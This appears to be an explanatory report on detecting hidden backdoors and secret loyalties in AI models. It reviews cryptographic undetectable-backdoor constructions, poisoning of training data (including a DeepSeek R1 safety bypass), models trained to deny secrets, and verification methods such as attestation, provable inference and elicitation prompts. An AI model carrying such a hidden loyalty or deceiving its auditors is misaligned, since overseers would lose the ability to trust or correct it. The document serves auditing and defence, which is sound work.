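The honest procedure draws each vector *gᵢ* at random from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and keeps it fixed, so training sets only the output weights *wᵢ*. A dishonest trainer can run the same procedure on the agreed data but draw the vectors from a distribution with a hidden regularity. The trainer can then use the key to make a small change to an input that reverses the classifier's answer.

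An efficient method for telling the two distributions apart would also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), such as estimating the shortest distance between two grid points. Cryptographers believe that these problems are infeasible to solve in hundreds of dimensions, even for quantum computers. The other white-box result covers one-hidden-layer networks that use the common ReLU operation instead of the cosine. It assumes that sparse PCA, the task of finding a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data, is hard.

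The proofs cover only these networks because they need a large set of weights that are drawn from a known random distribution and then left unchanged. The planter has to imitate that distribution, and the proof compares the imitation with it. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that the weights of a pretrained model follow no distribution that anyone can write down. Most networks start from random weights, but training then adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues, who describe their construction as a proof of concept, leave open whether the hidden regularity would survive training. There is no comparable proof that a backdoor in ordinary trained weights is undetectable, but the verifier also has no standard for what normal weights look like to test them against.

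Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. The planter activates it by adding the same vector to any input, so anyone who has a triggered input and its original can subtract the original to recover the vector.

### A wider class of models, at the price of obfuscation

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the developer obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand its code. The paper uses a particularly strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of equal size give the same output for every input, no efficient method can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

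In the "honest obfuscated pipeline" of Kalavasis and colleagues, an honest developer trains a model, obfuscates it and publishes the result. They proved that if one-way functions and this form of obfuscation exist, then for every such pipeline a dishonest developer can produce backdoored models that are white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Two years earlier, Goldwasser and colleagues had considered obfuscation and judged that its guarantees, applied naively, were too weak for white-box undetectability. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by having the honest developer obfuscate too, so a backdoored model only has to resemble another obfuscated network rather than an ordinary one.

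The paper also extends the idea to language models. A planter can hide a signal in the last digits of a number, but text has no such digits, so the paper assumes a method of steganography, which hides messages in innocent-looking text.

Known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow to apply to a real network, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. They suggest that companies have honest reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and the privacy of people in the training data. But a verifier can see that it has received an obfuscated program and can refuse it. A developer that publishes plain weights in a standard format, as developers of open-weight models do, cannot use obfuscation to hide a backdoor.

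### Knowing a collision that nobody else can find

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) proves that some backdoors in networks of many layers cannot be detected even by a verifier with white-box access and unlimited computing power. The result needs no obfuscation.

Their backdoor also works differently. A large change to the input leaves the output almost unchanged, whereas in the loan example a tiny change reverses it. They call two different inputs a collision if the model gives them nearly the same output. Collisions matter in systems that compare things, such as a model that turns images into lists of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. Someone who can create collisions at will can make such a system match two different images.

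The theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a matrix of random Gaussian numbers that training never changes. It compresses an input of *n* numbers into a much smaller set of *m* numbers.
- The remaining layers neither shrink nor stretch distances too much. Technically, they are bi-Lipschitz, so a small change in what enters them can't produce a very large change in what leaves them, and the reverse.
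- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The backdoor is a vector *z* that the first layer maps almost to zero. For any input *x*, the trainer can add *z*, and the network barely registers the difference. Bogdanov and colleagues measure how much this is worth by comparing the trainer with an outsider who has every weight but not *z*:

strength = (smallest output gap between two inputs that an efficient outsider can find) ÷ (largest output gap between *x* and *x* + *z*, over all inputs *x*).

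A strength above 1 means that the trainer can do something that no efficient outsider can. Theorem 7 states that anyone can modify any efficient training algorithm that meets the constraints so that it also outputs a backdoor *z*, with two guarantees:

1. The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models, including all their weights, is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors.
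2. The strength is at least about 2^(*n*/*m*) ÷ (√(*nm*) · β), where β measures how much the later layers distort distances.

The first guarantee is unconditional. The second assumes that lattice problems are hard. A more detailed version of the strength bound, for networks of depth *d*, is

α^*d* · 2^(*n*/*m*) ÷ (√*n* · *m*^(½+ε) · γ^(*d*−1)),

up to a constant factor. Here α is the slope that the network applies to negative numbers (often 1/100), γ limits how unevenly each later layer stretches its input, and ε is any positive number.

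Bogdanov and colleagues illustrate this with *m* = *n*^(1/2), *d* = *n*^(1/4), α of at least 1/100 and γ of at most 2^(*n*^(1/5)). If *n* is one million, roughly as for a one-megapixel greyscale image, then *m* is 1,000 and *d* is about 32. The compression contributes a factor of 2^1000. At the least favourable values they allow, the slopes reduce this by a factor of about 2^210, the uneven stretching by about 2^485, and the remaining terms (with ε = ½) by about 2^20. That leaves a strength of roughly 2^285, ignoring the constant. In general, the strength grows exponentially with *m*.

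In the same example, √(*m*/*n*) is about 0.03, so the best possible verifier would guess correctly about 51.6% of the time instead of 50%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that a quick test, adding up the squares of the first-layer weights, achieves roughly this advantage. Here the sum would average 1,000,000,000 for an honest model and about 999,999,000 for a planted one, but it varies by about 45,000 from one honest model to the next. A verifier would need thousands of independently planted models from the same developer to see the difference clearly. Still, an advantage of this size is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, so the backdoor would fail the stricter computational standard that Goldwasser and colleagues set, even though it withstands verifiers with unlimited computing power.

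#### What the trainer has planted

An honest model of this kind contains the same sort of collisions. There are 2^*n* candidate vectors with entries of +1 or −1. If one random row of the first layer maps a given candidate close enough to zero with probability *q*, then all *m* rows do so with probability *q*^*m*, and the expected number of suitable vectors is 2^*n* · *q*^*m*. At the threshold used in the proof, this number is large, and the actual number is usually close to it. So an honest first layer almost always has many such vectors, but nobody knows any of them, and finding one requires solving a hard lattice problem.

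The backdoor is therefore the dishonest trainer's knowledge of one collision, which is why even a verifier with unlimited time can fail to detect it. Such a verifier could find *z* by exhaustive search, but it would find similar vectors in an honest model too, and so would learn almost nothing about the trainer. For these networks, whether the model contains a backdoor depends on what its maker knows, and the weights hold almost no evidence about that. Bogdanov and colleagues note that an honest developer could keep such a vector as proof that it trained the model.

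Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse whether someone without the key could change the classifier's answers just as easily. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation, the lattice-based construction from 2022 has a strength of less than 1, which means an outsider can efficiently find more powerful altered inputs than the key provides. The proof of undetectability still stands, but the backdoor gives its planter no special power.

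#### Evidence from small networks

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration with greyscale pictures of clothing. The first layer compressed 784 pixels into 256 numbers, and a simple classifier using the model's output reached about 89% accuracy. At that size √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57, so the theorem gives only a very weak guarantee of undetectability. They leave an exact estimate for realistic sizes to future work.

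Bogdanov and colleagues also tried to break the backdoor in single-layer networks with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. The planted vector produced an output of length around 10⁻¹⁰, while the shortest outputs that three search algorithms could find had lengths between 0.03 and 0.13. The backdoor's strength was therefore about a billion, far more than the theorem guarantees at this size. However, the statistical guarantee does not cover a backdoor this strong, and a verifier with unlimited computing power could detect it. They think it plausible that no efficient verifier could, but have not proved it. Nobody has yet shown a backdoor that is both very strong and statistically undetectable in a network of practical size.

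### Whether the hardness assumptions survived 2026

Most of these guarantees would no longer hold if someone found a fast algorithm for the underlying problem. This was a serious possibility in 2026 because AI systems were overturning other standard assumptions about what computers cannot do quickly. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles. The proofs above do not assume that hypothesis, and the refutation has little immediate practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that could fit in any computer's memory.

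A more direct attack on lattice problems came on 30 November, when Anthropic published results found by one of its models. They include a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes cryptography more efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, describes the algorithm's running time as quasi-polynomial, which is only somewhat slower than polynomial. The attack is still hopeless in practice, because it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the current US standards.

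The backdoor proofs rely on unstructured lattices. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack on these, classical or quantum, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theoretical case for their security. The proofs assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, so even a quasi-polynomial attack on unstructured lattices would not formally contradict them, though it would weaken the guarantee at any given size.

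The black-box proof depends on digital signatures, and the news about their security was harder to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but said that the US government's new post-quantum standards were not among them. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), a news report, describes one cryptographer's inference from government guidance that widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, which common signature schemes rely on, are probably affected. The security firm Bitsight reads the same guidance more cautiously. There was no public record of a practical break.

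Even if the inference is right, the theorem still holds, because someone planting a backdoor needs only one secure signature scheme and can choose which to use. If a backdoor had already been built on a weak scheme, anyone who could forge that scheme's signatures could trigger the backdoor.

| Backdoor | What has to be hard | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, any classifier, black-box | Reversing some one-way function | Stands, even if particular signature schemes fail |
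| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features, white-box | Problems on unstructured lattices | Stands |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, white-box | Sparse PCA | Outside CIRG's assessment, which covers only lattices |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, obfuscated networks, white-box | Reversing some one-way function and seeing through the obfuscation | Outside CIRG's assessment |
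| Bogdanov and colleagues, deep networks with a fixed random first layer, white-box | Problems on unstructured lattices (for strength only) | Stands |

### Particular inputs and general aims

All of these backdoors let their owner make the model mishandle a particular input, such as a loan application or an image, by altering that input. A motivation, by contrast, has to affect the model's behavior in situations that nobody has prepared with a key.

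Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a backdoor can be undetectable only if triggered inputs are vanishingly rare in the data the model will operate on. This condition suits a backdoor triggered by a password, but not a general secret loyalty. If the opportunities that prompt such a loyalty arise in ordinary use, a tester could come across one without forging a signature, so the signature argument would not apply. The tester might still fail for other reasons, but none of these theorems rules out success.

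The signature argument applies to a password-triggered loyalty because it places no limit on what the model does after receiving a valid signature. The model could give a single wrong answer or make a sustained effort to serve a principal. If the planter protects such a loyalty with a signature, no efficient black-box test will activate it. Someone who reads the weights might still find the machinery for pursuing the aim, and only the work on obfuscation suggests a general way to hide it.

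The proofs also assume that whoever plants the backdoor controls the training procedure or the finished model, so they don't cover an outsider who can only add poisoned documents to the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning probably cannot achieve white-box undetectability, because existing statistical tests can detect the traces it leaves in a network.

### How much the architecture matters

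The white-box theorems cover few of the models that a verifier is likely to encounter. The first layer of a large language model is trained along with the rest, which breaks the first of Bogdanov and colleagues' constraints. Even an ordinary image classifier breaks the second, because it reduces its internal numbers to a handful of categories, and a layer that compresses them this much erases some differences entirely. Their demonstration therefore used a model that outputs lists of numbers for comparison. Other researchers have begun to extend undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, under different assumptions and with weaker guarantees.

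A dishonest developer could choose an architecture to which one of the theorems applies. But a verifier with white-box access could easily recognise an obfuscated program or a first layer whose weights still look random and untrained, and a government agency could exclude both in its contract. For a standard open-weight language model, the theorems do not show that a white-box search must fail, and how well practical scanners work has to be measured by experiment.

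### Who supplies the random numbers

Training uses random numbers throughout, including to set the starting weights. In the white-box constructions with random or frozen layers, the trainer cheats only in how it draws these numbers. The data, the training steps and everything else can be exactly as agreed. A verifier who checked everything else but trusted the random numbers would miss the backdoor.

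It would not help for the developer to disclose the numbers afterwards. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their white-box backdoors remain undetectable even then, because the tampered numbers look random to any efficient test. The verifier has to influence or check how the developer produces them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to do this, each combined with a proof that the developer carried out the agreed training correctly:

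- The verifier supplies the random numbers itself.
- The developer proves that it drew them honestly.
- Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly through a coin-flipping protocol, which prevents any one participant from fixing the result.

In a network of the kind that Bogdanov and colleagues studied, collisions would still exist even if the random numbers were generated honestly, but the developer would no longer know any of them. In the obfuscation attack, the developer can alter the model after training, so the verifier would have to check the obfuscation step as well as the random numbers.

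Goldwasser and colleagues see two drawbacks. Proving that a computation was correct takes the developer considerably more computing power than doing the computation, which is a serious objection when training is already expensive. More fundamentally, the approach suits a client that knows exactly what training it wants and is only renting computers. If the developer also designs the procedure and selects the data, a proof that it followed the procedure doesn't show that it designed the procedure honestly. They leave that harder case to future work.

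An agency that commissions a model could write one of these arrangements into the contract. Two states could generate the random numbers jointly, so that neither would have to trust the other to make them random. A company that downloads finished weights cannot use any of these arrangements, because the model has already been trained.

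## Getting access and checking how the model was made

A verifier needs access to training data, weights or random numbers to check them, and most of these have to come from the developer. Each kind of access supports different claims and leaves a dishonest developer different ways to cheat.

| Access | What it helps to establish | What a cheating developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How the model behaves on the inputs the verifier tries | Show the verifier a different model, or rely on a trigger that nobody tries |
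| Weights | Which model the verifier examined, and what a search of its internal workings can find | Deploy other weights, or hide the behaviour too well for current search methods |
| Training data | What the developer says the model learned from | Leave out the poisoned part, or include it in a form that looks innocent |
| Intermediate versions | When a behaviour appeared, and whether training went as declared | Withhold or fabricate some versions |
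| Logs | Who changed the data, code or weights, and when | Record a harmful step under a harmless name, or not at all |
| Staff | What people intended, and what the records omit | Confine the secret to a few loyal people |

Queries alone can support the claim that a model behaved well in tests. A verifier needs the kinds of access listed further down the table to claim that the model has no hidden trigger or that it pursues its stated goals.

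### The case for more than queries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives several reasons why querying a model is not enough. A model's answers to one kind of input are a poor guide to how it will respond to other kinds. An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, which makes searching for bad behaviour far more efficient than guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to see whether a suppressed behaviour comes back. The paper adds a further category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers the developer's code, data, documentation and internal test results, all of which help an auditor decide where to look.

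All of this applies to backdoors, except that no efficient search will find a trigger protected by a digital signature, even with access to the weights. There is also some direct evidence. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the think tank FAI, cite an experiment in which auditors uncovered a planted goal only when they had the weights and training data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Queries provide concrete evidence about the system itself, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs deeper access, but a suspected backdoor is probably such a case. It also describes black-box results as guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the auditor and the customers use the same model, which a verifier who distrusts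 the developer cannot assume.

Developers have real reasons to refuse deeper access. Anyone who copies the weights has the whole product, and the developer cannot take it back. Training data and methods are trade secrets, and the data may include personal information or expose the developer to lawsuits. To reduce these risks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run white-box tools through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises, under confidentiality agreements. A verifier can also offer these arrangements to test whether an objection is sincere. If the developer still refuses after the verifier has addressed its stated concern, the refusal is weak evidence that something is wrong.

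### Whether the audited model is the one in use

The audited model may not be the one customers use, because a dishonest developer could give auditors a clean model and customers a compromised one, or an honest developer could update its model the day after the audit.

If the customer holds the weights, a cryptographic hash solves most of this problem. A hash is a stronger kind of checksum, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The developer publishes the hash before the audit, which commits the developer to one file. The auditor then hashes the weights it examines, and the customer hashes the weights it installs. If all three hashes match, everyone has the same file.

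A digital signature on the hash shows who released the file, so a thief or a middleman cannot substitute a different one. If the developer must record every signed release in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed, it cannot quietly give one customer a special version. The signed record should cover the chat template, the software and its settings as well as the weights, because a backdoor can depend on any of them. None of this stops a developer from signing a model it has compromised.

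A seller that hosts the model could still report the correct hash while running something else. Hardware attestation is one remedy. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software and weights it loads and signs the hash with this key. The customer then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. Confidential computing features make it hard for the machine's operator to alter the program while it runs.

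A cheating seller might extract the key from a chip or get help from the manufacturer. The seller could also attest one machine and send the agency's requests to another, unless the protocol ties every reply to the attested machine.

Another remedy relies on mathematics instead of a chip manufacturer's honesty. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which the provider commits to a model and then proves that this model produced a given reply. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights. The prototype, FlashProve, works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports what it costs:

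- The provider commits to the weights once, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
- A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and the customer can check it in about 17 seconds.
- Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much computing as ordinary use of the model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

Few sellers could afford to prove every reply at that price, but spot checks are feasible. If the agency demands proofs for one reply in 1,000, chosen after the replies arrive, the seller's computing costs rise by about 7%. A seller that used another model for 1% of replies would have a 95% chance of failing at least one of 300 random checks. Random checks would probably miss a seller that cheated on only a few sensitive requests, but the agency can also demand proofs for the specific replies it depends on.

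FlashProve is still a prototype, and its developers do not guarantee that the technical paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code match. Even a flawless version would only show that replies came from a particular set of weights, so somebody would still have to inspect those weights for a backdoor.

### Whether the declared training produced the weights

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of training data came from and what happened to it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping such records, along with tamper-proof logs of who touched the training systems. In a 2025 case they describe, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek used the text to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. Good provenance records would have let the developer trace the text to its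 source and find other models trained on it, though they might not have prevented the bypass.

Provenance records are better at protecting an honest developer than at protecting a verifier from a dishonest one. A dishonest developer can leave a dataset out of the record, or list it accurately and count on it looking harmless. To catch omissions, the verifier has to check that the declared data produced the weights.

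#### Re-running part of the training

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A verifier can use them as follows:

1. The developer commits to every checkpoint, the training code, the random numbers and the exact order of the data by publishing their hashes.
2. The verifier picks some intervals at random.
3. For each one, the verifier loads the checkpoint at the start, trains it on the declared data, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

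The developer has to commit to its records before the verifier chooses which intervals to check, or it could prepare honest records for those intervals alone. The odds are the same as for spot checks on replies, so 300 random checks would very probably catch a developer that used undeclared data in 1% of the intervals. But a backdoor may need undeclared data in far fewer intervals. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly, Rando and colleagues used on their largest model came to about 420,000 tokens. If a developer divided that training run into 10,000 intervals, each would contain about 26 million tokens, so all the poisoned documents could fit into one. A verifier who re-ran 100 random intervals would have only a 1% chance of checking that interval. The experiment scattered the documents at random, however, so it does not show that putting them all in one interval works equally well. The verifier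 can improve its odds by focusing on later training, where someone planting a backdoor has the most control.

Exact comparison is also difficult. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits of the result, and the differences grow as training continues. The verifier therefore has to accept small mismatches, and a developer might hide deliberate changes among them. Deterministic software removes the random differences, and Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports that this adds about 5% to the cost. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists code and data designed to fool a verifier who re-runs only part of the training as an unsolved problem.

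#### Proofs of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes checks to supplement re-running the training. One uses the fact that a model briefly fits examples it has just seen better than similar new ones. The verifier measures a checkpoint's error on data the developer says it used shortly before the checkpoint and on data it says it used after it. If the error is no lower on the earlier data, the developer probably did not train on them at that point.

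This check can expose a developer that lists respectable data it never used. It is much less useful for finding data the developer secretly added, because the verifier can measure the model's error only on examples it has.

In principle, a developer could prove that it followed a declared training procedure without revealing the data or weights. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) argues that such proofs can work for the largest models. It also notes that regulators who classify models by training compute currently rely on developers' own reports, because there is no technical way to verify training yet.

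Neither re-running the training nor proofs solve the problem that Goldwasser and colleagues set aside, in which the developer also chooses the data. A developer could declare poisoned data that look innocent, like those in the Phantom Transfer attack, and still pass every check. The checks remain useful because they force the developer to put the poison in the declared data, where a verifier who is allowed to read the data can look for it. Experiments have begun to measure how well monitoring the data can detect a narrow loyalty.

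### Inspection tools that are themselves compromised

All of these checks use software and chips, which someone planting a backdoor could also tamper with. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler for ordinary software, which turns readable source code into machine instructions.

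Thompson's compiler made two secret additions. When it translated the program that checks passwords at login, it added a password known to Thompson. When it translated a new copy of the compiler, it added the instructions for both tricks. Once a working copy of this compiler existed, he could delete every trace of the tricks from its source code. An inspector could read the source of the login program and of the compiler, find both clean, rebuild everything from that source with the compromised compiler, and still end up with the backdoor.

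No person can read billions of training documents, so verifiers use AI models to search data, grade test answers and summarise logs. If the developer supplied those models, or built them from the model under suspicion, they may share the suspect model's loyalty and overlook evidence of it. An auditor who runs white-box tools on the developer's machines also has to trust those machines to report the weights and internal activity accurately. Companies already use their own models to review safety work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section in which its model Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its own models. That may be a reasonable way to find errors, but a verifier who doubts the model should give its review little weight.

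Software engineers can partly counter Thompson's attack by rebuilding the compiler with a second, unrelated compiler and checking whether the final results match bit for bit. Someone planting a backdoor would have to compromise both compilers in the same way to escape notice. A verifier can likewise have AI models from unrelated developers search the same data, but their answers will differ for innocent reasons, and they may share blind spots because they were trained on much of the same text. Small, simple tools are easier to trust. FlashProve comes with two separate proof checkers, one of them written in Lean, a language that let FlashProve's developers prove that the checker accepts only valid statements. The two checkers agreed on every test proof.

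### Verification between states

Rival states face all these problems at once, because each has to assume that the other controls its own companies, chips and records. Baker and colleagues draw on 18 expert interviews to describe six approaches meant for computing on the scale of thousands of AI chips running for months.

| Approach | What the verifier would use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that the chips keep of their own activity | The states may not trust the chips' suppliers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
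| Network taps | Data passing between chips, compared with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Physical measurements such as power use, compared with what the declared work should need | Nobody has solved some of the technical problems, and the analysis needs a separate trusted computing cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A few loyal accomplices may keep the secret |
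| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted communications | Third parties cannot easily confirm the findings |

Together, these approaches should show whether each state used its declared chips as it said and whether it has undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues think each approach, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat. The personnel-based approaches could start soon, but a determined state could probably evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

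The ranking of verification methods may be different for hidden aims than for limits on computing. Teaching a model a backdoor can take only a few hundred examples, which would barely register on a power meter. A whistleblower may know why the developer added those examples, which chips don't record. But so small a change may need only one or two accomplices, leaving few people who could report it.

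#### A design without trusted chips

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that two hostile states could add to existing data centres. Cankaya treats any chip that a state did not make itself as untrustworthy, even after inspection. The system works in four steps:

1. Simple devices on the network cables record the data entering and leaving the AI servers.
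2. The inspecting state receives only signed hashes of these records. The state that owns the servers keeps the records themselves.
3. Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to enter the matching records into a sealed computer system with no outside connection.
4. That system re-runs the recorded work, checks that it produces the same results, and releases only an answer in a format that both states agreed in advance.

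Processors from different supply chains repeat each security-critical calculation and compare results, so one compromised chip cannot determine the result. Guards and cameras watch for physical tampering. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

Random checks can be enough because a state that signs an agreement wants its cheating to stay secret. Cheating does not pay if

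*p* × *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain. If exposure would cost a state ten times what it hopes to gain, a detection chance just above 10% is a sufficient deterrent. The calculation is less reassuring when the prize is a hidden hold over a rival's military systems, for which a state might accept a great deal of risk.

A hash might fail to match because of cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit, so failed checks need interpreting. The system won't deter cheating if states can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every mismatch as a violation. Cankaya suggests agreeing beforehand on a series of steps that require increasing disclosure and end with a finding of error or malice.

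#### From computation to aims

If such a system worked perfectly, the inspecting state would know which data and code produced the other side's model, which model produced each output, and that the other side ran an agreed test and reported the true score. It would still not know what the model is disposed to do outside the test. Baker and colleagues make the same point about rules in general. A verifier may establish that a model scored below some limit, but it takes separate analysis to determine whether the limit addresses the real danger. A secretly loyal model can pass these checks because every declared computation really took place.

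These records may become more valuable with time. If a state has committed to hashes of its checkpoints and data, it cannot secretly change them later, so a verifier with the right to re-examine them could apply detection methods that don't exist yet.

### METR's review of Anthropic

When a verifier cannot settle a question by technical means, it has to rely on judgement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a recent example from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It assessed Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from bad aims of their own.

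METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples Anthropic had withheld from the public. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR made small wording changes and clarifications after hearing Anthropic's comments.

METR thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk, but attributed that level mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to the company's safeguards or how it had trained the models. METR's assurance will therefore lose its main support as models become more capable. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than someone reading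 only the public version would conclude.

The review is about a company checking its own models, mostly for aims that arose by accident. Anthropic's report claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, but the public version covers that risk in less than a page. A verifier who suspected Anthropic would also have to find out whether the internal report was truthful, and could not do so by reviewing that report alone.

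METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on a different part of an earlier Anthropic report. It agreed that the risk from models automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and relied partly on its own tests. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". Outside reviewers can catch such mistakes without special technology.

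METR's access has since grown. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. However, the public has not always seen more evidence as a result of greater access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed, saying that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose Anthropic's cuts, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

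### Verifiers with interests of their own

Some critics think METR does not deserve that trust. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges wrote before the October arrangement began, but that arrangement also exists because Anthropic chose to offer it. METR has shown that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, but not how it would behave if a finding threatened the company's survival.

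Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies should publish their evidence, because auditors have no settled methods to apply and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify or refute. Publication would let many people with different biases examine the same material, so less would depend on any one person's judgement. However, someone planting a backdoor could also read exactly how the verifier searches and prepare for it. A verifier could publish its results and past methods while keeping some current tests secret.

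Governments can compel access that a nonprofit has to negotiate, but they have interests too. Dillingham and colleagues point out that every American institution now placed to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch. Those agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president or themselves. They also have power over developers, including through Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. A developer might tilt its models to please the government without being asked. Dillingham and colleagues propose an independent technical team that reports to Congress, and suggest that private researchers start by auditing the commercial models officials already use.

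Members of Congress would bring their own loyalties to such a team, but those loyalties differ from the executive's, so the two evaluators are unlikely to ignore the same secret. An agency choosing auditors can similarly list the principals a model might plausibly serve and make sure that, for each one, at least one auditor would gain from exposing the model's loyalty to that principal.

A state that inspects a rival's AI system may also try to steal from it. Cankaya assumes that the inspecting state wants the weights, code and training data, so the design gives the owner a copy of everything that leaves the monitoring devices. The owner can recompute the hashes that the devices send and would notice if a device sent anything else.

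## Testing behaviour from outside

A customer can query a model even if the developer refuses every other kind of access. With queries alone, an auditor can try to get the model to state a hidden aim or put it in situations where it might act on one.

### Drawing out a secret

The obvious method is to ask the model whom it serves, and when and how it does so. This works only if the model can describe its hidden behaviour and nobody has trained it to deny that behaviour. Anyone who planted a hidden loyalty in the model would expect the question, so a denial is weak evidence.

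Other techniques try to get past a trained denial. A language model continues whatever text it receives, and markers in that text show which parts belong to the user and which to the assistant. An auditor who controls the raw text can rearrange it:

- **Starting the model's answer.** The auditor writes the opening words, such as "My secret is", and lets the model continue. The hope is that the likeliest continuation of a confession is a true one. In a variant, the auditor opens a "hidden scratchpad", which the model may treat as private.
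- **Letting the model write the user's turns.** Training in secrecy may apply mainly to the assistant's role, so the model may give something away when it writes as the user. In a longer version the model writes both sides of the conversation and so interrogates itself.
- **Plain completion.** The auditor removes the chat format and has the model continue an ordinary document, for example one that begins "The assistant has a secret loyalty to". Without the format, the assistant's trained habits may not take effect.

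*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested these techniques on models trained to use a secret in their answers but deny knowing it. One model followed coded instructions in its prompts, one used the user's gender to shape its answers, and one gave hints about a word that it would never say. A smaller AI model then tried to guess the secret. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer or had it write the user's turn, the guesser succeeded more than 90% of the time with the coded instructions and the gender. Both techniques did poorly with the forbidden word because training had suppressed the English word. Asking for it in another language helped. The guesser had advance information about what kind of secret to look for, which a verifier usually lacks.

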